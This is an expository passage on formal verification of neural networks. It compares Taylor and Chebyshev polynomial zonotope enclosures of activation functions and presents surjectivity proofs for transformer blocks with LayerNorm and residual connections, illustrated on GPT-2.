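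To bound a linear function aᵀy of the network's outputs, a solver searches for non-negative multipliers λᵢ such that the quadratic e − aᵀy − Σλᵢqᵢ is never negative. Then aᵀy ≤ e wherever all the qᵢ are non-negative. Each direction a gives one half-space containing the image, and intersecting the half-spaces for several directions gives a polytope around it.

A polynomial zonotope is the image of a cube under a polynomial map instead of an affine one, so it can be curved. For example, the points (α, α²) with α in [−1, 1] form an arc of a parabola. Constrained polynomial zonotopes add polynomial equations between the variables. With u₁ = ½ + ½α₁, u₂ = ½ + ½α₂ and the single equation (1 + α₁)(1 + α₂) = 0, one such set describes the two unit segments that earlier needed a hybrid zonotope. *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (Zhang, Niazi and colleagues,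 2026) uses constrained polynomial zonotopes for systems with unknown dynamics.

Polynomial maps send polynomial zonotopes to polynomial zonotopes, but the sigmoid does not. The Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, a counterpart of Fourier–Motzkin elimination for polynomials, implies that every polynomial zonotope can be described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, combined with "and" and "or". The graph of σ over an interval has no such description, because e⁻ˣ = (1 − σ(x))/σ(x) would then be an algebraic function, which it is not. Polynomial zonotopes can therefore only approximate this graph.

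### Chebyshev polynomials instead of Taylor polynomials

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, study which polynomial to use in place of an activation function. For each neuron, their method bounds the range of the pre-activation, replaces the activation function with a polynomial on that range, and adds an interval [−r, r] that covers the approximation error. As in a star set, the variables α carry over from layer to layer.

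Most existing tools use Taylor polynomials, which match the function and its derivatives at the centre of the range. The Taylor series of σ at 0 converges only for |x| < π, because 1 + e⁻ˣ is zero at the complex numbers x = ±πi. On a wider range, raising the degree eventually makes the approximation worse. A Chebyshev interpolant instead agrees with the function at points spread over the whole range and packed more closely near its ends. These are the largest errors for σ on [−4, 4], where the function itself varies by less than 1:

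| Degree | Taylor | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The gains on whole networks were smaller. Xie and Alanwar trained tanh networks with 200 neurons per layer to classify points on a three-armed spiral, then tested where in the plane they could prove that the label stays constant on a small box around a point. With three hidden layers, degree 4 and boxes of half-width 0.18, the Taylor method failed to prove this for 46.5 per cent of the plane and the Chebyshev method for 39.6 per cent. At half-width 0.12, the figures were 24.7 and 23.6 per cent. Splitting each of these smaller boxes in two lowered the Taylor figure to 22.1 per cent with twice the computation, so splitting helped more than changing the polynomial.

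They also tested a handwritten-digit classifier with six hidden layers. The Chebyshev method proved that the label stayed constant over the full range of contrast changes, up to 30 per cent, for 58 of 60 digits. The Taylor method proved this for 52 and interval arithmetic for none. The input set had only two variables, brightness and contrast. Letting every pixel vary separately would require 784 variables, too many for their dense representation.

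The size of the advantage depends on how tight the Taylor bounds are. In the first runs, the gap on the spiral was ten to twenty percentage points, but it fell to five to seven after Xie and Alanwar tightened the Taylor method's error bounds. On the published control benchmarks they tried, with the standard input sets, the two methods gave the same enclosures to eight digits.

Their method also encloses softmax. In one test, the scores had centres 1.5, 0 and −1, and each could change by up to r. The first label stays ahead exactly when r < 0.75, since 1.5 − r must exceed 0 + r. Bounding the softmax outputs proved this up to r = 0.456 with intervals and r = 0.622 with degree-4 Chebyshev polynomials. The enclosure is more useful when the softmax is inside a network, where later layers use the softmax weights themselves.

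### Blocks that can produce every output

Modern networks usually wrap each attention layer or small feedforward network f in a normalisation and a residual connection, giving the block x + f(LN(x)), where LN is LayerNorm. Although LN's outputs are bounded, the block can output any vector.

This holds because x + g(x) takes every value y when g is continuous and its values have length at most M. For a given y, let F(x) = y − g(x). Every value of F lies within M of y, so F maps the closed ball of radius M around y into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a closed ball into itself has at least one fixed point, so some x satisfies x = y − g(x), which gives x + g(x) = y.

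Boundedness is essential. With g(x) = −max(0, x) on the real line, x + g(x) = min(0, x), which is never positive.

Jiang and Haghtalab use the same argument. The outputs of LN lie in a closed ball, and a continuous f is bounded on that ball, so g(x) = f(LN(x)) is bounded. They apply Brouwer's theorem to a larger ball, centred at the origin with radius M + |y| + 1. Using the smaller ball also shows that some suitable input lies within M of the target.

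This proof needs the ε in LN, although their formula leaves it out and they say this does not affect the proofs. Without ε, LN has no continuous extension to the constant vectors. For example, if f is the identity, γ = 1 and β = 0, LN without ε always adds a vector of length √d in the direction of x minus its mean, so the block never outputs 0. With ε, LN is continuous and the theorem holds.

Jiang and Haghtalab call a class of blocks almost always surjective if, for all parameters outside a set of zero volume, the block reaches every output outside a set of zero volume. They find:

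| Block | Almost always surjective? |
|---|---|
| ReLU or GeLU network with one hidden layer | No |
| Attention alone | No |
| Either of these with LayerNorm and a residual connection | Yes |
| Retention, a form of attention without the softmax | Yes |

GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. A "no" means only that the block is not surjective for a set of parameters with positive volume. For ReLU networks, the proof chooses output weights that are all positive for one coordinate, so that coordinate can never fall below its bias. With ten hidden neurons and random signs, this happens about one time in a thousand for a given coordinate. The theorem does not establish how often trained layers fail to be surjective. Checking a given ReLU network for surjectivity is hard, as the last section explained, but the wrapped block needs no check.

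Retention is unbounded, so it needs a different proof. Jiang and Haghtalab solve for the inputs one position at a time. After a change of variables, each step asks for a solution of f(x) = y, where

f(x) = Mx + (xᵀNx)x

and M and N are matrices. For almost all such matrices, f(x) grows without bound as x does. The proof uses the Brouwer degree, which in ordinary cases counts the solutions inside a large ball, each with a sign of 1 or −1. The degree stays the same as the target moves from 0 to y, provided no solution crosses the edge of the ball. For the target 0, x = 0 is one solution. Since f(−x) = −f(x), the others come in pairs x and −x with equal signs. The total is odd, so it is not zero, and f(x) = y has a solution.

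### Tokens and bounded inputs

Composing surjective blocks gives a surjective map, so a stack of transformer blocks can produce any sequence of final vectors from some sequence of input vectors. Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated this on GPT-2 by finding input vectors that make the model output a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published in 2025, years after the model was trained.

A user of a language model cannot choose such vectors freely. The model looks up each token, a word or part of a word, in a fixed table of vectors. Because the vocabulary is finite and prompt length is limited, there are finitely many prompts and so finitely many outputs. Surjectivity over continuous vectors does not determine which outputs these are. GPT-2 also applies a final LayerNorm after its last block, so the vectors it uses to choose tokens lie in a bounded ellipsoid.

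Generating text one step at a time restricts the outputs further. Jiang and Haghtalab consider a model that feeds its output vector b₁ back as the next input to produce b₂. The residual connections carry b₁ through to b₂, and everything the blocks add is bounded, so the distance between b₁ and b₂ has a fixed upper limit.

Image generators that turn random noise into a picture by deterministic steps take continuous inputs. If each step has the form x + g(x), with g continuous and bounded, then every picture has a noise vector that produces it. The theorem does not show how likely that vector is or how to find it.

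Surjectivity also does not determine the image of a bounded input set, which most verification problems concern. For a single block x + g(x), the proof by Brouwer's theorem gives partial information. If g(x) has length at most M and the inputs fill a ball of radius R > M around the origin, the outputs stay within the ball of radius R + M and cover the ball of radius R − M. For a small ball around one input image or prompt, R is usually less than M, and the argument does not guarantee that the block reaches any particular output.
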